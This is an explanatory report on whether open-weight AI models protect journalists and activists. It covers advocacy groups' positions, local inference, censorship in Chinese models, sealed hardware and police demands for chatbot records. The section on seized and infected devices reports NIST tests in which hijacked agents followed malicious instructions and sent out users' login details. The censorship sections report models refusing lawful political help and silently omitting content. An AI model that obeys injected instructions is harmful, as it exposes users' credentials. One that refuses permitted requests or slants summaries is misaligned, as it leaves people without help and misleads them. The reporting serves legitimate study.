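# The digital rights argument that open AI models protect dissidents and civil society

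## What have EFF, CDT, Access Now and Mozilla said about open AI models?

The digital rights argument for open AI models is that running a model on their own machines gives journalists, activists and other civil society groups private, independent tools, and that governments can more easily watch users when a few companies operate all the capable models. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), Access Now and Mozilla, which campaign on civil liberties and the internet, have defended the open release of AI models. Their best-known joint texts defend it on grounds of safety, competition and outside scrutiny, and do not mention dissidents or state surveillance. Anyone making the argument about dissidents has to rely partly on passages in those texts and partly on inference.

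EFF is an American nonprofit that litigates and campaigns for free speech and privacy online. CDT (2024) describes itself as a nonprofit that works to advance civil rights and civil liberties in the digital age. Access Now is an international group that defends the digital rights of people at risk and runs a security helpline for activists and journalists. Mozilla consists of a nonprofit foundation and the company it owns, which makes the Firefox browser. Mozilla (2024) told the US Commerce Department's export-control bureau that it had invested $30 million in Mozilla.ai, a research and development venture, and $35 million in technology start-ups, some of them in AI. It also gives away software for running language models on a user's own device.

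### Open-weight and closed models

An AI model is, in practice, a very large set of numbers called weights. Training on many examples sets the weights, and the model uses them to compute its answers, so anyone who has the weights can run the model. A model is open-weight if anyone can download, run and alter its weights, even if the developer doesn't publish the training data and code. Users of a closed model don't have the weights and must send their questions to the provider's servers, and the provider can change the model or close their accounts.

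The groups mostly write "open source" or "open models". Mozilla (2024), in comments to the US standards agency NIST, used "open-source models" loosely for models with public weights, free downloads and generally permissive licences. CDT pointed out that open models differ from open source software in some cases, because some developers publish weights under licences that forbid certain uses.

*Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the US agency that consulted on open-weight models that year, describes three consequences of publishing a model's weights. Outsiders can fine-tune the model, which means training it further on new material, such as text in a language the developer neglected. The developer cannot take the weights back. The French company Mistral, for example, released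 its Mixtral 8x7B model over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that no single party controls. People can also run the model on their own hardware, so nothing they type goes to the developer, and this is the basis of the privacy argument. NTIA saw a drawback to each consequence. Fine-tuning can strip out safety features, nobody can recall a model that turns out to be dangerous, and a developer who cannot see what users type cannot spot abuse.

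How much those harms count against open models depends on marginal risk, which is the harm an open model adds beyond what closed models and older tools already allow. If a forger can already fake a photograph with Photoshop or a closed image generator, one more downloadable image model may add little. In February 2024, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues at Stanford and Princeton set out this way of assessing open models, and both the digital rights groups and NTIA adopted it. The same test should apply to claims that open models protect people. An open model protects an activist only to the extent that it does something that a closed model, or the encrypted software already on the activist's phone, does not.

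NTIA's consultation concerned models with at least tens of billions of weights and the potential for serious misuse, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks. The agency included models with fewer than 10 billion weights in the baseline of existing technologies it used to measure added risk. Models that run comfortably on an ordinary laptop are mostly in that smaller class, so a restriction on the large ones would have spared many of the tools a lone reporter could use. The groups rarely distinguished between large and small models. CDT's examples of open models included Llama 2, but also BERT and the speech recogniser Whisper, which both have far fewer than 10 billion weights.

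### The statement of 2023

People from all four groups signed Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, an open letter from autumn 2023, published in the week of the UK AI Safety Summit. The following week, two signatories, Mark Surman of Mozilla and a co-author, published Mozilla's *A Third Way on AI* (2023). They thought the summit had begun with too much focus on existential risk, disliked the talk there of licensing large language models, and feared that speculative dangers would become a reason to shut down open-source AI.

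The signatories mainly argued that public access and scrutiny make technology safer. They called the idea that tight proprietary control is the only protection from large-scale harm "naive at best, dangerous at worst". They said openness should support independent research into what AI systems can do and what harm they cause, public accountability through better tools for regulators, and lower barriers for new developers. They admitted that malicious people can abuse open models and that ill-equipped developers can deploy them badly. They replied that the same has held for proprietary technologies "time and time again", but they gave no example and did not address the fact that a provider can cut off someone who abuses a closed model, while nobody can do that once a model has been downloaded.

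The letter gathered 1,821 signatures. The 82 prominent signatories on its published list are individuals shown with their affiliations, including Surman for Mozilla, Alexandra Reeve Givens for CDT, Corynne McSherry for EFF and Brett Solomon for Access Now. Their signatures are weaker evidence of an organisation's position than a signature by the organisation itself. The evidence is weakest for CDT, EFF and Access Now, which did not host the letter and have one affiliated signatory each on the list, compared with Mozilla's eight. Three people from Mistral, two from Meta and one from the venture capital firm a16z also signed, and all three companies had a commercial interest in governments leaving open models alone. Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate whom the Philippine authorities prosecuted repeatedly, appears high on the list. Of the prominent signatories,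 she most readily brings the dissident argument to mind.

The joint statement that Ressa signed does not make that argument, though. It does not contain the words "dissident", "privacy" or "surveillance", and it mentions activists and journalists only once, in a list of the signatories' professions. The signatories warned about the harm of concentrated power to competition and innovation, and the only monitoring they discussed was regulators' monitoring of AI systems. The breadth of the coalition may be part of the reason. It included government ministers from France and Taiwan, and its members acknowledged that they disagreed about how developers should release open models.

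### The consultation of 2024

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 instructed the Commerce Department to seek public views on models with widely available weights. The department's NTIA opened the consultation in February 2024 and received 332 comments. Digital rights groups had a second reason to comment. They feared controls on publishing weights after Alan Estevez, the department's head of export controls, said publicly in December 2023 that a team was looking at large language models.

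On 25 March 2024, two days before the deadline, 23 organisations and 24 academics sent Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo a letter titled *Openness and Transparency in AI Provide Significant Benefits for Society* (2024). This time organisations signed in their own names. CDT, Mozilla and EFF signed, but Access Now did not. No commercial AI developer signed, but Joelle Pineau, whose affiliation on the 2023 statement was Meta, signed as an academic at McGill University.

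The signatories put forward three points of consensus:

- Open models bring substantial benefits, which policy should sustain. They help small firms and scientists, they make it easier for outsiders to check AI systems against the law, and they speed up research into safety.
- Policy should rest on clear evidence of marginal risk. To judge a claim that open models help disinformation campaigns, for example, officials should compare them with closed image generators such as DALL-E 3 and with Photoshop. The computing power that went into a model is a poor guide to its danger when officials use it alone.
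- Where officials find a definite marginal risk, they should choose a remedy that fits it. The signatories preferred enforcement of existing law, such as civil rights and consumer law, to broad export controls, which they thought impractical, harmful to research and perhaps unconstitutional.

The signatories conceded that they "do not claim that openness is always beneficial". Their second point set a higher standard of evidence for the government than for themselves. They wanted rigorous evidence of added harm, while their own case for the benefits relied heavily on the record of open source software, which has an estimated value of more than $8 trillion. That record is a reasonable analogy for open AI models, but it is not direct evidence of their benefits.

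Under a heading on civil and human rights, the March 2024 letter says that open models let researchers and journalists audit AI systems and report on how they affect different groups of people. A footnote explains that auditors learn more with white-box access, meaning access to a model's weights and inner workings rather than only its answers. The journalists in this passage investigate AI, whereas the dissident argument concerns journalists who use AI in their work and have sources to hide. The letter mentions privacy as one of the areas of law that outsiders could check an AI system against. The word "surveillance" appears once, in a footnote quotation that lists surveillance technology among the many things that run on open-source software.

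One clause comes closer to the dissident argument. The signatories noted that the US government funds open source projects for purposes that include "protecting human rights", cited a State Department programme for a free and open internet, and wrote that openness in AI can provide similar benefits. Such programmes have paid for tools against censorship, so an informed reader can see the outline of the argument there, though the signatories did not state it.

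CDT followed with a 40-page comment on 27 March, covering the benefits of open models, their marginal risks, and the policy options, including the First Amendment's limits on regulation. It grouped the benefits into distributing power, catalysing innovation and ensuring transparency, and warned that regulation based on speculative risks might undermine democratic values. Its concern about power was that a handful of companies with closed models might come to decide what knowledge and expression people can get from AI. CDT also reported from its own interviews that businesses building on closed models struggle when the provider changes the model or the terms of service. An activist group that depends on a closed model would presumably have the same problem, but CDT's evidence came from businesses.

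CDT was cautious about comparing open models to open source software. It observed that Google's open source Android system and Chrome browser challenged Apple and Microsoft but also increased Google's own structural power, and it wrote that the history of open source is "not a promise" about open models. Its opening examples also include the Signal protocol, the open source encryption used by Signal and WhatsApp. This is perhaps the most important open source technology for people who fear surveillance, but CDT mentioned it to show how much everyday software depends on open code.

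Mozilla also sent a submission. In a post summarising it, Mozilla (2024) argued that openness in AI has several dimensions, spurs competition, spreads the gains from innovation, and advances science, accountability and safety by allowing independent scrutiny. In the same post, it accused leading AI companies of citing misuse as cover for "a clear agenda to stifle competition". When Mozilla restated parts of the submission that October, its examples included Google's publication of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and research on open models that exposed ways round the safeguards of closed ones. It also cited Common Voice, its crowdsourced collection of speech in many languages, which helps communities that AI training data tends to neglect, but none of these examples concerns a user hiding from a government.

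Access Now did not sign the joint letter and filed its own comment. Open Source Initiative, which maintains the definition of open source software, summarises that comment in two sentences in *Compelling responses to NTIA’s AI Open Model Weights RFC*, a selection of submissions. Access Now asked NTIA to think broadly about how AI is consolidating corporate power, and to consider how models affect marginalised communities and the Global South. The selection has no comment from EFF, whose clearest contribution to the consultation was signing the joint letter. The notes to NTIA's report also quote Access Now's comment, but in support of the case against openness. The quoted sentence warns that "nefarious actors" can obtain open models, remove their safety features and use them to produce disinformation and abuse at scale. Access Now is not necessarily an opponent of open models, but it works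 more directly with activists under threat than the other three groups do, and its warning makes it hard to treat the four as a bloc with one position.

In July 2024, NTIA reported that there was not enough evidence to show either that restrictions on open-weight models were warranted or that they never would be. It recommended that the government leave the weights unrestricted for now, collect and evaluate evidence on the risks, and stay ready to restrict access if those risks grew. The agency acknowledged that under this plan, proof of a serious danger might come only after someone had built or released a dangerous model. Mozilla's *NTIA Affirms the Importance of Openness in AI* welcomed the outcome and asked for further measures, including public money for open source AI and a role for the agencies that protect civil rights.

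The government agency NTIA was more direct about privacy than either of the joint texts. It named among the main benefits of open models that people can use them without sharing data with third parties, and gave healthcare and finance as examples of where such confidentiality is needed. EleutherAI, a nonprofit that builds open models and signed the joint letter, likewise mentioned medicine, government benefits and personal finances in its own comment, according to the Open Source Initiative. The same argument extends easily to a dissident's notes, although dissidents worry about a state that can also seize their laptops, while hospitals mostly worry about leaks and privacy law.

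### Mozilla's case since the consultation

CDT, EFF and Access Now took these positions in 2023 and 2024, under the Biden administration. Mozilla restated its own in March 2025, when the Trump White House asked for ideas on a national AI Action Plan. Mozilla (2025) summarises that response under the headings of openness, competition and accountability. Mozilla complained that a handful of companies were positioned to control the major AI systems. It opposed export controls on open-source AI and asked for precise measures against particular harms instead of limits on models. Its reasons were largely economic. It argued that more of the world's products would be built on American AI, and it cited a McKinsey survey, from a report Mozilla had collaborated on, in which 60% of decision-makers said open-source AI cost them less to implement than proprietary tools.

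Mozilla had meanwhile become more careful about how it described openness. Its *Policy Readout Columbia Convening on Openness and AI*, which records a meeting that fed into the NTIA submission, noted that opening different parts of an AI system brings different risks. Mozilla's *Navigating the Future of Openness and AI Governance* (2025) reported that many participants at a Paris workshop wanted policymakers to treat models, data and tools as separate components, each with its own benefits and risks. It also warned that "open-source" can come across as an ideological stance. Separating the components is useful for the dissident argument because running a model locally requires the weights and some software, but not the training data, which matters far more to an auditor.

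Open models are also supposed to free activists from dependence on a provider, and Mozilla's later papers present this benefit as one for governments. In its October 2024 comments to the export-control bureau, Mozilla quoted a think tank's view that open models reduce reliance on single vendors for "AI-powered defense systems". In March 2025 it hoped that federal, state and local governments would adopt open models to save money and avoid lock-in to one supplier. Mozilla was writing to officials, so it naturally described what governments would gain. But a police force or intelligence service that runs its own model escapes the provider's rules as completely as an activist does.

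## How would an open model protect a journalist or an activist?

For an activist, the main attraction of running a model locally is that no provider receives their files. CDT wrote in its 2024 comment that models such as Mistral 7B had become small enough to run on a laptop or even a phone, so "data need not travel the internet or go to anyone's cloud". Surman (2023), the president of the Mozilla Foundation, told a US Senate forum that open source could help people run AI models "on their private devices with private data". Tiwari (2024), Mozilla's director of global product policy, repeated the idea in Senate testimony the next year. Both organizations were describing a benefit to ordinary users. Tiwari listed the prevention of unlawful surveillance among the civil liberties that AI developers should respect, but did not connect it to local models.

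CDT and Mozilla claim that open models offer privacy, adaptability and outside scrutiny. To see what these mean in practice, suppose a reporter has recorded an interview with a source the police want to identify. The reporter now wants a transcript and a short summary.

### One interview, handled two ways

With a closed service, the reporter logs in, uploads the audio and types an instruction. Encryption protects the file on its way to the provider and usually on the provider's disks, but not while the model processes it. The prompt then sits in memory as plain text, according to *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026). A dishonest employee or an intruder could read it there, and if the provider keeps a copy, a court can order the company to hand it over.

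A reporter can download an open speech recogniser, such as Whisper, and an open language model to a laptop, then disconnect from the internet. The speech recogniser turns the audio into text, and the language model summarises it. The laptop does all the computing, and the results stay on its disk.

| Who holds it? | Closed service | Laptop |
|---|---|---|
| Recording | Reporter and provider | Reporter |
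| Prompts, transcript and summary | Reporter and provider | Reporter |
| Account details | Provider, and a payment company if the reporter pays | Nobody, if the download needs no account |
| Network address | Provider and internet company, at every session | Download site and internet company, when the reporter fetches the models |

The download leaves a trace showing that the reporter has the models, but nobody outside learns when the reporter uses them or on what material.

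Mozilla has tried to make local use easier for people who aren't programmers. Its llamafile project packs a model and the software that runs it into a single file. Firefox's translation feature also works on the user's device, and Tiwari told the senators that it doesn't send the page's text or address to Mozilla's servers or anyone else's. A reporter can therefore read a foreign website without a translation company learning which one.

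### What a laptop can run

Memory is the main limit on local use, because the computer has to hold all of a model's weights while it runs. A simple rule gives the amount:

**memory in bytes = number of weights × bits per weight ÷ 8, plus overhead**

Developers often publish weights at 16 bits each. People who want to run a model on modest hardware commonly round the weights to 4 bits, which cuts the memory needed to store them to a quarter but loses some accuracy. The weights of a 7-billion-weight model then take up 7 billion × 4 ÷ 8, or 3.5 billion bytes.

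| Number of weights | Memory at 4 bits, before overhead | Suitable machine |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 3.5 GB | Most recent laptops |
| 70 billion | 35 GB | A workstation, or an expensive laptop with 48 GB or more |
| 1 trillion | 500 GB | A server with several specialised processors |

Kimi K2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has about a trillion weights. A reporter can download it but can't run it on a laptop.

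The overhead includes a working record of the text the model is processing, so it grows with the length of the text. In *On-Premise AI for the Newsroom*, Hagar, Diakopoulos and Gilbert (2025) tested three open models on a MacBook Air with 24 GB of memory. By the rule, the 4-bit weights of Google's Gemma 3 12B take up only 6 GB, but the model still ran out of memory on a collection of 292 legal and business documents about Donald Trump's golf course in Aberdeen.

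The other two models completed the task, which was to plan searches, write reports that cited the documents, and merge the reports into a brief. This typically took two to three hours. Alibaba's Qwen 3 14B was the most reliable. The documents supported 95% to 98% of the claims in its search reports, and all its citations pointed to real passages. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B did well on the golf course documents but badly on a collection about AI and the environment, where it often referred to documents it had not retrieved, probably because its training data covered the subject. Even Qwen added two severe fabrications when it merged its reports on the golf course. Newer models of similar size have come out, so these error rates are probably out of date, but the reporter would still have to check the summary against the recording.

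Open models also trail the best closed ones. The *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), put that open-weight model about eight months behind the frontier in April 2026. Models that run on a laptop are presumably further behind, since laptops can't hold the largest open models. The gap may matter little for transcribing and summarizing, but a good deal more for tracing money through thousands of company records.

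A possible compromise is to remove the identifying details locally and send the rest to a stronger closed model. OpenAI has released Privacy Filter, a small open model for this purpose. The Decoder reports that it has 1.5 billion weights, runs on a laptop and detects eight categories of personal data, including names and addresses. It works less well on text in languages other than English, and OpenAI recommends human review in sensitive cases. Even if a filter removed every such detail, the remaining story might still identify the person if no one else could have told it.

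### Organisations that run their own models

The fullest account of local use by a civil society group comes from Malaysia. Yusof and Nurliza (2026), in *Tech Tarik*, describe a workstation that Sinar Project, a civic technology organisation, bought for a joint project with the free expression group ARTICLE 19 and Malaysia's Centre for Independent Journalism. It cost about 28,000 ringgit and took ten months to buy because prices kept rising and parts were scarce. Staff use it to run Qwen and Gemma models that write code, transcribe audio and answer questions about multilingual documents, including files on 1MDB, the state investment fund at the centre of a corruption scandal. The machine can serve only one or two people at a time.

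Sinar Project bought the workstation mainly to learn how AI systems work, so it could argue about policy with officials and companies. It also values being able to keep its partners' data away from outsiders. Yusof and Nurliza report that the document search gives accurate answers with citations that staff can check quickly, but give no measurements.

In Britain, the charity mySociety has fine-tuned a version of Meta's Llama and uses it to flag immigration correspondence on WhatDoTheyKnow, its website for freedom of information requests. mySociety's *Running open LLM models* (2025) gives this as an example of working with private data without sharing it with third parties. The Spanish investigative nonprofit Civio is building a local AI agent to manage its relations with more than 2,300 small donors. The project's first rule is that the data never leaves the office, according to de Vega's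 *Civio is building an AI agent for donor management*. In a repressive country, exposing a list of an organisation's supporters could be as dangerous as exposing a secret source.

These cases are good evidence that small organisations can keep sensitive files in-house, but much weaker evidence that doing so has protected anyone from a government. Such protection would be hard to document even if it had occurred, because an arrest that was avoided would not appear in any record.

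### Seized and infected devices

Running the models locally makes the laptop more important to protect, because it holds the audio, the transcript, the summary and perhaps a history of the prompts. Disk encryption helps if the police seize the laptop while it is switched off, but it does little against spyware that reads the screen or an officer who can force the reporter to give up the password. A closed service doesn't solve these problems, because spyware can watch the upload and a seized laptop may still be logged in to the account. But a reporter who expects a search at the border might sensibly prefer to keep the recording on a server abroad and nothing on the laptop.

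AI agents, which open files and use other programs on the user's behalf, add to the danger. Meredith Whittaker, the president of the encrypted messenger Signal, has called agents such as Microsoft's Copilot a backdoor to private data, as reported by Constantin (2026) in *Signal's Meredith Whittaker says AI chatbots 'are not your friends'*. Running an agent locally doesn't fully address her concern. NIST found that agents running DeepSeek's most secure model at the time were on average 12 times more likely than leading US models to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from the user's task. In NIST's simulation, hijacked agents sent out users' login details. A reporter who lets a local agent open a stranger's documents while the laptop is online could expose the private data that local use was meant to protect.

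### Neglected languages

Suppose the source speaks a Ugandan language that most commercial models handle poorly. Without a usable local transcript, the reporter may have to use a closed service or hire a translator, who would then also know about the source.

Other developers can fill the gap by fine-tuning an open model on text or transcribed speech in the language and publishing the result. CDT observed that English dominated most major open models, but that researchers had used Llama 2 to train Southeast Asian language models that better reflected local norms and laws. Some closed providers also let customers fine-tune their models, but CDT pointed out that customers can't move a fine-tuned model to another company's service.

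*Guided Intelligence*, a China Media Project study by Colville, Yang and colleagues, reports that developers have more recently built a chatbot for Ugandan languages on Alibaba's Qwen. The reporter benefits only if someone has already adapted a model to the right language, for speech as well as text. An adapted model can also inherit the biases of the model it was built on.

### Looking inside the model

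Auditing can reveal such biases. With white-box access, auditors can calculate which words in a prompt most influenced an answer, and they can search systematically for inputs that make the model fail. They also don't need the company's permission. CDT cited an open letter in which more than 300 researchers complained that AI companies had suspended researchers' accounts and changed their terms of service to deter some kinds of testing.

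CDT's main example, now dated, was a March 2024 study of dialect bias by Valentin Hofmann and colleagues. They found that GPT-4 was more likely to suggest a death sentence for defendants whose statements were in African American English. They also wanted to compare the probabilities that models gave to a full set of adjectives about African Americans, but OpenAI's interface returned probabilities for only the five most likely next tokens, which are words or parts of words. They couldn't calculate GPT-4's perplexity either, a measure of how improbable a model rates a piece of text. OpenAI could have made both tests possible by providing fuller output from GPT-4, without publishing its weights.

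Later work makes a better case for having access to the weights themselves. *Steering the CensorShip* (2025) identified a pattern of activity inside a small DeepSeek model that closely tracks how far the model suppresses its reasoning on sensitive subjects. According to *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026), open weights also make it easier to tell whether censorship comes from the model or from a filter around it, which outsiders can't determine for a closed system. The reporter is unlikely to do this analysis but needs someone to do it, because a summary with omissions looks much like a complete one.

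### Censorship in Chinese open-weight models

Chinese companies now publish the strongest open-weight models. In NIST's tests of hacking ability, for example, Moonshot's Kimi K3 overtook another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, which had led the open-weight field in June 2026. Chinese rules require AI services to restrict content that threatens state power, national unity or social stability. Some of those restrictions remain when people run the models on their own machines.

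In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) collected about 10,000 prompts that DeepSeek's R1 censored and other leading models did not. The censorship persisted when they ran the model privately. In 97% of these cases, R1 skipped its usual reasoning and gave a stock answer favourable to China instead of refusing. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025), an audit of DeepSeek, likewise found that only 12 of 646 sensitive topics produced an error or an empty reply, while subtler omissions were common. A reporter who would notice a refusal might miss the omission of a sentence about government transparency.

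The most telling experiment for activists is in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026). Liu, Yu and colleagues asked ten models for help with lawful, non-violent political activity, changing only the city names and the word for the government. The four main Chinese models refused 86% of the requests set in China and 24% of the same requests when set in a foreign democracy. When asked to help organise a petition, Kimi K2.6 gave a practical plan for a Canadian city, but for Chinese cities it declined and pointed the user to official channels. The models were also more likely to refuse requests to organise people than requests to express an opinion, even when the organisers supported the government.

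US models also refused more often when requests were set in China (23%) than when they were set in the foreign democracy (0%). An activist with no connection to China may therefore still get less help from a leading Chinese model than from a US one.

Liu and colleagues could not separate the effects of what the models had learned from those of filters on the companies' servers, and other tests show that both affect responses. In *InfoOps Bench* (2026), DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 96% of harmless political requests but only 18% of those involving criticisms of China that are common in mainstream reporting. Kimi K3's compliance fell by 64 percentage points, but Moonshot's servers had blocked 55 of the 200 prompts about China.

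Running the weights privately removes such a filter but doesn't always produce franker answers. Colville and colleagues compared the downloadable Kimi K2 Thinking, without internet access, with the version on Moonshot's website. The downloadable version's answers stayed close to the official line, while the website gave balanced answers on some subjects, drawing on sources such as Human Rights Watch, and cut off its answers on others.

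The language of the prompt also affects a model's answers. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* found that the model agreed with about 26% of Chinese Communist Party talking points when prompted in Chinese and 7% when prompted in English.

These experiments mostly tested questions and requests for help, whereas the reporter wants a summary of an existing text. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) provides the nearest evidence. It asked models from Chinese providers questions about company reports, and they refused only 18 times in 23,736 attempts. But three DeepSeek models refused the same five questions about a state-owned drinks company whose annual report quotes a speech by Xi Jinping. Those tests used hosted services, so filters may have caused the refusals. The same services could well refuse to summarise a transcript in which the source criticises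 Xi.

Fine-tuning can remove some of the censorship. *Six misconceptions* describes groups that trained R1 on factual answers to questions it had avoided, or edited the weights most closely associated with censorship. The resulting models refused less and kept most of their ability. The slant seems harder to remove than the refusals. Colville and colleagues found official narratives even in "uncensored" versions of DeepSeek. They also tested a model that the Japanese company Abeja had built on Qwen, and one of its answers about Xinjiang expressed an inclination to support the Chinese government's position.

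Albergotti (2026), in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, reports that the American company CTGT trained a new model on the answers of DeepSeek V4 Flash, and that the new model did not inherit DeepSeek's censorship. However, CTGT tested only one pair of models, and it sells customised models. Few newsrooms could afford to train a model this way.

A simpler remedy for a reporter with a laptop is to choose a model made outside China. Google, OpenAI, Meta and Mistral have all published models small enough to run on a laptop. The results may be somewhat worse, since Qwen was the most reliable model in the newsroom test by Hagar and colleagues. For work that has nothing to do with China, a reporter might reasonably accept the risk of using Qwen.

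### Open models on other people's servers

Many people who use open models rent them from a hosting company instead of running them themselves. For the interview, the first column of the table then applies again, with the host in place of the provider. A host may even be a worse choice than a large closed provider. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes a campaign in which the security researcher HD Moore planted fake secrets in prompts to AI providers and watched for anyone who tried to use them. OpenRouter, which passes users' requests on to many hosts, then disconnected three of them. The three handled at most 0.5% of its traffic, but their customers had no obvious way to know that anything was wrong.

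Some services try to solve this with sealed hardware, which runs the model in a protected part of the machine that the operator can't read. Before sending anything, the reporter's device requests a certificate from the server, signed by the chip, that identifies exactly which code is running. If the certificate matches the published fingerprint of code that outsiders can inspect, the device encrypts the prompt so that only that code can decrypt it.

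Apple's Private Cloud Compute works this way for AI requests that leave the user's device. The security blog Unmitigated Risk stresses in *A CA Built for the Threat Model We Actually Have* that the user's device, not Apple, decides whether a server is acceptable. Constantin (2026) reports in *Marlinspike says AI safety builds ‘a machinery of mass surveillance’* that Signal's founder, Moxie Marlinspike, runs Confer, a chatbot whose conversations only the user can read. The Freedom of the Press Foundation, which works on digital security for journalists, thinks Confer might be worth trying but notes that the free version uses a rather limited model. In its article *Confer*, heise online could not establish which model that is and assumed it was open.

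Sealed hardware weakens the privacy argument for open weights, because it can protect users of closed models as well. Muffett's *Moxie Marlinspike, of Signal fame, announces partnership with Meta* quotes a March 2026 post in which Marlinspike announced that he would bring Confer's technology to Meta AI, and Miller reports that OpenAI is testing a similar service. If these services work, a reporter could use a much stronger model than a laptop can run, and the company would not see the interview. The company would normally still know the reporter's account and network address, and it could close the account. A model on a disconnected laptop avoids both problems.

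It is also unclear how far users can trust sealed hardware, or "trusted execution environments". Phala, one of the three hosts that OpenRouter apparently disconnected, offers only sealed-hardware services. Unmitigated Risk (2026) supports the technology but warns that the list of known vulnerabilities grows every year and that the system for checking certificates does not work at scale. In *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs*, EFF's Portnoy and Klosowski (2026) are also unconvinced that sealed hardware makes AI compatible with secure messaging, which assumes that a conversation is private to the people in it. If the source sent the recording over Signal, it exists on two phones, and uploading it to even the best-protected server creates a copy that the source may never have agreed to.

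## Does concentration in closed providers make state surveillance easier?

A few companies run the chatbots that most people use, and a closed provider typically stores all its users' conversations. A government that wants to read those conversations, or control what people do with AI, therefore has to compel, pay or pressure only a few companies. Open models let people avoid this exposure, because someone who runs a model locally leaves no conversations with a provider.

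CDT feared that a handful of companies might control "knowledge and expression", and Mozilla complained about concentrated power. Both concerns are part of this argument. CDT also called open models a decentralised alternative, much like social networks built on open standards. But neither group said that a state could use the companies' power.

EFF and CDT have since written more directly about surveillance, as police began asking for chatbot records and the Pentagon came into conflict with Anthropic, which makes Claude. In its posts on these events, EFF calls for warrants, new laws and less data storage. The posts do not mention open models, so the claim that open weights are the remedy is still an inference.

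### Legal demands for records

The first known federal warrant for ChatGPT records became public in October 2025, when the service had about 800 million weekly users. Homeland Security agents wanted to identify the administrator of several dark-web sites carrying child sexual abuse material. He had told an undercover agent about his ChatGPT prompts, so they asked OpenAI to find the account behind those prompts and hand over its owner's details and other conversations. In *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant*, Riana Pfefferkorn (2025) thought the warrant was properly limited to one person but worried that later ones might not be. If OpenAI can find one account from a prompt, it can presumably list every account that entered a similar prompt.

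Lawyers call a demand for such a list a reverse warrant, because police start with a search term or a place and look for a suspect. Concentration matters most for these warrants. In 2019, police in Virginia wanted to know whose phones had been near a robbed credit union, and they used a warrant to make Google search the accounts of hundreds of millions of users. If a thousand small companies had held those records, police would have needed a warrant for each. Concentration matters much less when police already have a suspect, since a small provider must also answer a valid warrant. For example, the FBI knew whose account it wanted when it obtained a suspect's prompts to Grok, xAI's chatbot.

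Governments are asking for chatbot records much more often than they did two years ago. The figures below come from OpenAI's *Report on Government Requests for User Data* for late 2024 and the same months of 2025, and from its *Trust & transparency* page.

| Requests to OpenAI | July–December 2024 | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content, such as prompts and answers | 13 | 75 | 146 |
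| Other data, such as names and payments | 57 | 224 | 620 |
| Emergencies | 1 | 10 | 28 |

Requests for content rose elevenfold in 18 months. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI handed over content in 62 of 75 cases, covering 84 accounts. Anthropic's *Government Requests Report* lists two content requests for the same period, covering eight accounts, and the company provided data for both.

These numbers are very small for services of this size and are not evidence of mass surveillance. The companies do not break them down by offence, so nobody can tell from them whether any request concerned a journalist or an activist. The totals also exclude national security demands, which US companies may report only in broad ranges. OpenAI's range for late 2025 was 0 to 249, so it could have received none.

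Private lawsuits can expose records too. In May 2025, in the copyright case that the *New York Times* and other publishers brought against OpenAI, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT logs that it would otherwise have deleted. EFF objected that the court had disregarded millions of people's privacy based on an unsupported suspicion that users who delete their chats are hiding copyright infringement. The duty to keep new chats ended that September. In the meantime, chats that users deleted stayed on OpenAI's servers, and investigators could have obtained them with a warrant.

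Wang then ordered OpenAI to give the newspapers 20 million anonymised logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT User Logs in Copyright Suit* (2025). The programmer Simon Willison (2025) quoted OpenAI's reply that it knew of no court that had ordered personal information to be handed over on such a scale. Within a few months the demand had grown to more than 100 million conversations, according to *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* The newspapers are not a state, but their lawsuit shows how many people a single order can affect when one company holds the records.

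### Whether police need a warrant

EFF argued in December 2025 that the US Constitution's Fourth Amendment already requires police to get a warrant for chat logs, as it does for email. It gave "how to protect myself at a protest" as an example of a prompt that could reveal someone's politics. Pfefferkorn (2026), in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, reaches the same conclusion under the Stored Communications Act, the federal law on records held by communications companies. She argues that prompts and answers are the contents of electronic communications. She notes that the Homeland Security agents cited this Act in their application, but concedes that they may have copied the wording from a template.

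On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court strengthened the case for requiring a warrant. In *Chatrie v. United States*, which arose from the Virginia robbery, it ruled 6–3 that police conduct a search when they obtain someone's phone location records from a technology company. EFF expects the ruling to protect other app data as well. But chat logs are not location data, and Best Lawyers finds firmer support in a 2010 appeals court decision that protected email. *Old Doctrines, New Terrain*, the law firm Perkins Coie's account of a 2026 conference panel, describes the constitutional status of chatbot conversations as an open question, although the panellists thought that police generally need a warrant. IAPP, the privacy professionals' association that held the conference, lists CDT's Jake Laperruque among the participants.

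The Supreme Court also left open whether a warrant covering everyone near a crime scene can ever be valid. UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) raises the same doubt about warrants covering everyone who typed a particular search term. Until courts settle the matter, much depends on company policy. OpenAI's US business requires a warrant or its equivalent before it discloses content, whereas xAI's policy also mentions subpoenas, which police can often issue without a judge. In a concentrated market, one company's policy affects a large share of users.

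### Government contracts and provider refusals

Governments can also pay providers to help them analyse data they already have. In March 2026, EFF described how US border and immigration agencies buy advertising and phone-location data on Americans instead of going to a judge. A bill to close this loophole passed the House of Representatives in 2024 but failed in the Senate. AI makes these purchases more worrying because it can assemble profiles from datasets too large for people to read.

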